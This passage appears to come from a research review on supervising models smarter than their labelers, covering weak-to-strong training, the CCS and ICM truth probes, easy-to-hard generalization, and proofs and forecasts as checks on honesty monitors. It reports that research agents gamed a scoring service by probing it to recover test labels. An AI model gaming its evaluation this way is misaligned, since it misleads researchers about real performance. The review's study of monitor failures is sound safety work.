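1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. These are the weak labels.
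2. Train a large model on the weak labels only.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to measure what it could have achieved.

The main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the small supervisor is 60% accurate, and the large model reaches 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels, then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/30, or 0.5. A large model that only imitated its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

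| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to about 0.4 when the two models are closer in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Students outperformed their supervisors almost everywhere, probably because a large model has already learned most of what it needs in its initial training and the labels mainly indicate which task to perform. The result was weakest on the third task, the one closest to how developers train chatbots.

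The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so some of the answers they shared must have been wrong. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, before the student had seen all the data once. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the label, reduced the copying. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made little difference on some datasets and worsened results on a few.

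Finding the best point to stop training required correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping at that point raised PGR by 10 points compared with stopping at the point chosen using the weak labels. Someone supervising a model that exceeds all human experts would have only the weak labels for choosing when to stop.

Burns and colleagues name two other differences from that situation. Future models may be able to imitate human mistakes much more easily than today's large models can imitate the mistakes of small ones. Today's models also learned from text written by people who could do these tasks, which may make the models' ability to do them unusually easy to bring out.

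#### Later work

Theorists disagree about why student models surpass their weaker teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations that rely on the student having some advantage, such as greater capacity or stopping training before it learns the teacher's errors, and asks whether any such advantage is necessary. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still perform worse than those trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong weak labels can severely harm performance when the student faces a different kind of data.

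Automated research achieved a much higher PGR. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine Claude agents look for better training methods. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on math and coding tests. But the weak and strong models had only 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. When the team tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

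The 0.97 also doesn't show that weak labels are enough. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring service that used the correct labels. Some recovered individual test labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Others noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, but could discover them because they had correct labels and logs. They recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

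### Consistency in place of labels

If labelers can't be trusted, one alternative is to use no labels and look for answers that are consistent with each other. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true, whoever is judging them.

#### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues built a truth probe, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), on this idea.

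1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average activations for all "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the words themselves.
4. Train a linear probe to output a probability of truth for each version, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimizing the average of

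loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero, which prevents the probe from always answering 0.5. For "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", a probe with p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.85 has a loss of 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125. With 0.5 for both, its loss would be 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 80%. CCS trains without labels, but its training loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". The researchers used labels to score it both ways and kept the better result.

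Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that properties unrelated to truth can also minimize the loss. Any yes-or-no property of a question will do, such as whether it contains the letter Q. If p⁺ is 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, and p⁻ is the opposite, then the two always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

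The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about movie reviews. The CCS probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of them detected the added word perfectly instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a reviewer called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. These probes are uncomfortably close to human simulators, even though they were trained without any human labels.

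#### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a stronger notion of fit. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* or ICM, searches for a set of labels from which the model can predict each label given all the others. It scores a labeled set D by

U(D) = α · Σ log P(label | its example and all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

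where α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the second part, the search could simply give every example the same label, which is highly predictable. The search has five steps.

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and remove contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or return to one that already has a label.
3. Show the model the other labeled examples and choose the label it finds most probable.
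4. If this creates a contradiction, such as two different answers to one math problem both labeled true, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest U.
5. Keep the change if U rises by some amount Δ. If U falls, keep it with probability e^(Δ/T), where T shrinks over time, so that the search can leave a poor starting point but gradually settles.

The model then trains on the labels it has produced. The table gives accuracy on new examples.

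| Task | Correct labels | Crowd labels | ICM | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is a math solution right? | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA: is an answer true? | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca: which reply is better? | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Blog posts: which author is a man? | 80.5% | – | 79.7% | – |

On Alpaca, the crowd labels came from one person per item and the test labels from a majority vote of four people. The blog posts are the most relevant case because people guessed the blogger's gender correctly only 60% of the time. The correct labels came from the bloggers' own statements about themselves, so the researchers could confirm an ability that human judges lack. They also used ICM to train a version of Claude Sonnet 4 as an assistant. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, although another model did the scoring.

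ICM can't find a concept that the model doesn't already connect with the task. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

Another test compared ICM's labels with labels that had the same accuracy but random errors. Models did substantially better with ICM's labels, probably because those fit the model's own understanding of the task. This helps in training, but it makes such labels risky for testing a monitor, because the model and probes on its activations are likely to make the same errors.

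Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, doubt that the benchmarks were hard enough to be informative. Just showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the performance gap between asking it directly and showing it many correctly labeled examples. A simple method that fed the model's predictions back to it and removed contradictions closed 83–100%. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels again gave better results.

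They also found that correct labels had leaked into the TruthfulQA result, so the 90.9% is not fully unsupervised. The contradiction check forced all answers with the same correct label to get the same predicted label. For a question about Europe's biggest city that isn't a seat of government, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, and the check required the model to label all four true or all four false. If the model correctly labeled one false, the check made it label the other three false too.

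When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to 46%. Without correct labels to check against, they would not have known when to stop or that anything had gone wrong.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that coherence works as a preference for simple explanations, with simplicity measured by the pretrained model. That model has learned from more data than any alternative, so it is the best available guide when labels are few. This case for coherence is reasonable, but if the training text consistently repeats a human misconception, coherence may well favor that misconception.

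#### Three harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual datasets are too convenient because truth is their most prominent feature, true and false examples are balanced, and every question has an answer. They removed each of these properties in turn and tested CCS, several prompting methods, and a probe trained on labeled easy cases. They did not test ICM, but they included a prompting method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

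*Features more prominent than truth.* One test used pairs of solutions to math problems, one right and one wrong. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the loss seems to depend on how prominent the feature is. Another test asked whether political statements were factually correct. Almost every method's predictions matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. Only ensembles of probes based on the main directions of variation in the activations avoided this.

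*Unbalanced examples.* An experimenter looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless ones. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, every method that learned from them had an AUROC of 0.75 or less. But imbalance didn't always hurt CCS on math solutions. It did as well or better when all the training examples were wrong, but clearly worse when all were right.

The researchers mixed math solutions with statements that have no correct answer, namely political values such as what the government ought to do. A good method should be confident about the math but not about the values. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math, but none was much more confident about math than about values. Every method scored below 60% on the paper's measure of this difference, where equal confidence gives about 50%.

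Combining many probes, or adding labeled easy cases to CCS, helped in some cases but not reliably. Even these results somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers used correct labels to decide which side of each unsupervised probe meant "true". Canavan and colleagues are most concerned about failures that go undetected. Someone using such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice would have no labels to show that it had stopped working.

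A consistency check can prove that some of a model's verdicts are wrong, but a perfect result doesn't prove that they are right. A model that labels "Sydney is the capital of Australia" true and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" false passes every such check. Success on one dataset also doesn't justify trust on another, because a different feature may be most prominent there.

### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

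Another option is to use labels only where people are reliable, and hope that the model or probe generalizes to harder cases. Studies disagree on whether this works. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which easy training data did almost as well as hard data, and others in which hard data did better.

Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as hard. Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of models on six datasets. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

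P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

In one study, researchers sorted questions into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. When the gap was large, training sometimes made a model worse. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly correlated weakly with difficulty for models. An experimenter who trains on cases that labelers find easy therefore can't tell how much the easy and hard cases differ in difficulty for the model.

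*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) is more encouraging. Training on problems about small graphs improved performance on larger ones with every method except plain supervised training. Transfer was harder when the same problems appeared in a different form, which suggests that changing a problem's size may hinder transfer less than changing its form.

The study by Canavan and colleagues shows that one success is an unreliable basis for generalizing. They trained a probe only on Marks and Tegmark's comparisons of numbers. On the malicious commands, it had an AUROC of 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, better than any method trained on mostly safe commands, but only 0.67 with a smaller model. On the political statements, the output of a probe trained on the same comparisons tracked political leaning more closely than factual accuracy.

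Tests of this kind can show that a method carries over to particular hard cases, but only cases for which the researchers have correct answers to score against. "Hard" in these studies means that models often fail, though some labelers can still tell which answer is right. A method whose errors begin exactly where labelers can no longer check, as the human simulator's do, would therefore pass every one of these tests.

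In the most useful hard cases, such as the blog posts, the truth is on record but people judging the same evidence would usually get it wrong. A monitor's success on these cases is evidence that it isn't simply imitating human judgement. We would still want to see it succeed on several unrelated tasks before trusting it on a new one.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a proof can settle a claim that no available labeler could have judged. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules. It can check a model's proof without having the model's knowledge or being able to find the proof itself.

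The Omni-MATH-2 problem about integer pairs is a small example from 2026. The pair (9, 2) is not among the four pairs in the reference answer, but it meets the condition, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17, 9² + 2² = 85 and 85 = 5 × 17. This calculation is a one-line proof in Lean that the reference is incomplete, and it would outweigh the verdicts of any number of judges who trusted the reference.

GPT-5's full answer makes a stronger claim, that the condition holds exactly when m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). Checking individual pairs cannot prove this, since there are infinitely many. Ballon and colleagues confirmed it with the help of several language models, which might share a mistake. A machine-checked proof would establish the claim regardless of how reliable those models were.

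A checked proof shows only that the formal statement is true. One could also prove in Lean that all four pairs in the reference satisfy the condition. That proof would be valid, but the reference would still be incomplete, because the question asks for all such pairs. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the question, and some parts of a question are hard to formalize. This one asks for the pairs "in explicit form", and no theorem can settle whether an equation that the pairs satisfy is explicit enough.

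Proved statements make very good test items for truth probes because their answers are known. An experimenter could collect theorems that look false to most mathematicians, along with false statements that look true, and see whether a probe classifies them by their actual truth or by how they look. This would test for a human simulator without relying on human labels. But a probe that passes might have learned something specific to mathematics. Most claims that people want checked, such as those about history, medicine or a model's own conduct, can't be formalized in Lean, so a good result would be a reason to test the probe on those claims too.

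### Forecasts settled later

Later events can also supply labels that nobody could have produced when the model made its statement. Suppose that in January 2026 a model said, "Keir Starmer will still be Prime Minister on 1 August 2026." A labeler could only have guessed whether this was true, but Starmer's term ended on 20 July, so it was false. An experimenter who had saved a monitor's verdict in January could score it in August. The model can't have memorized the answer, and the label doesn't depend on a labeler's opinion.

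One outcome is weak evidence about whether a forecast probability was reasonable. If the model had given Starmer a 70% chance of staying, his departure would not have shown that 70% was unreasonable. Many forecasts together are more informative. If a model gives each of 200 independent events an 80% chance and its probabilities are accurate, about 160 of them should happen, with a 95% chance that the count falls between 149 and 171. A count of 130 would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

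An outcome, like any factual label, can't validate an honesty monitor. Its accuracy as a label also depends on how someone records it. In the diamond example, the predictor only has to forecast what the camera will show. It could be right every time, even when the camera shows a diamond that a thief has already taken. A long record of accurate forecasts would show that the predictor knows what the camera will show, but not whether its reports about the diamond are true. To test those reports, someone would have to go into the vault and examine the diamond.

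For many important questions, an experimenter may have to wait years for an outcome, by which time the model is obsolete. Others, such as why a past event happened, may never be settled. A model's good forecasts about elections or prices are some evidence about its answers to similar questions over similar periods, but they are weak evidence about its answers when the information it has indicates that nobody will ever check them.
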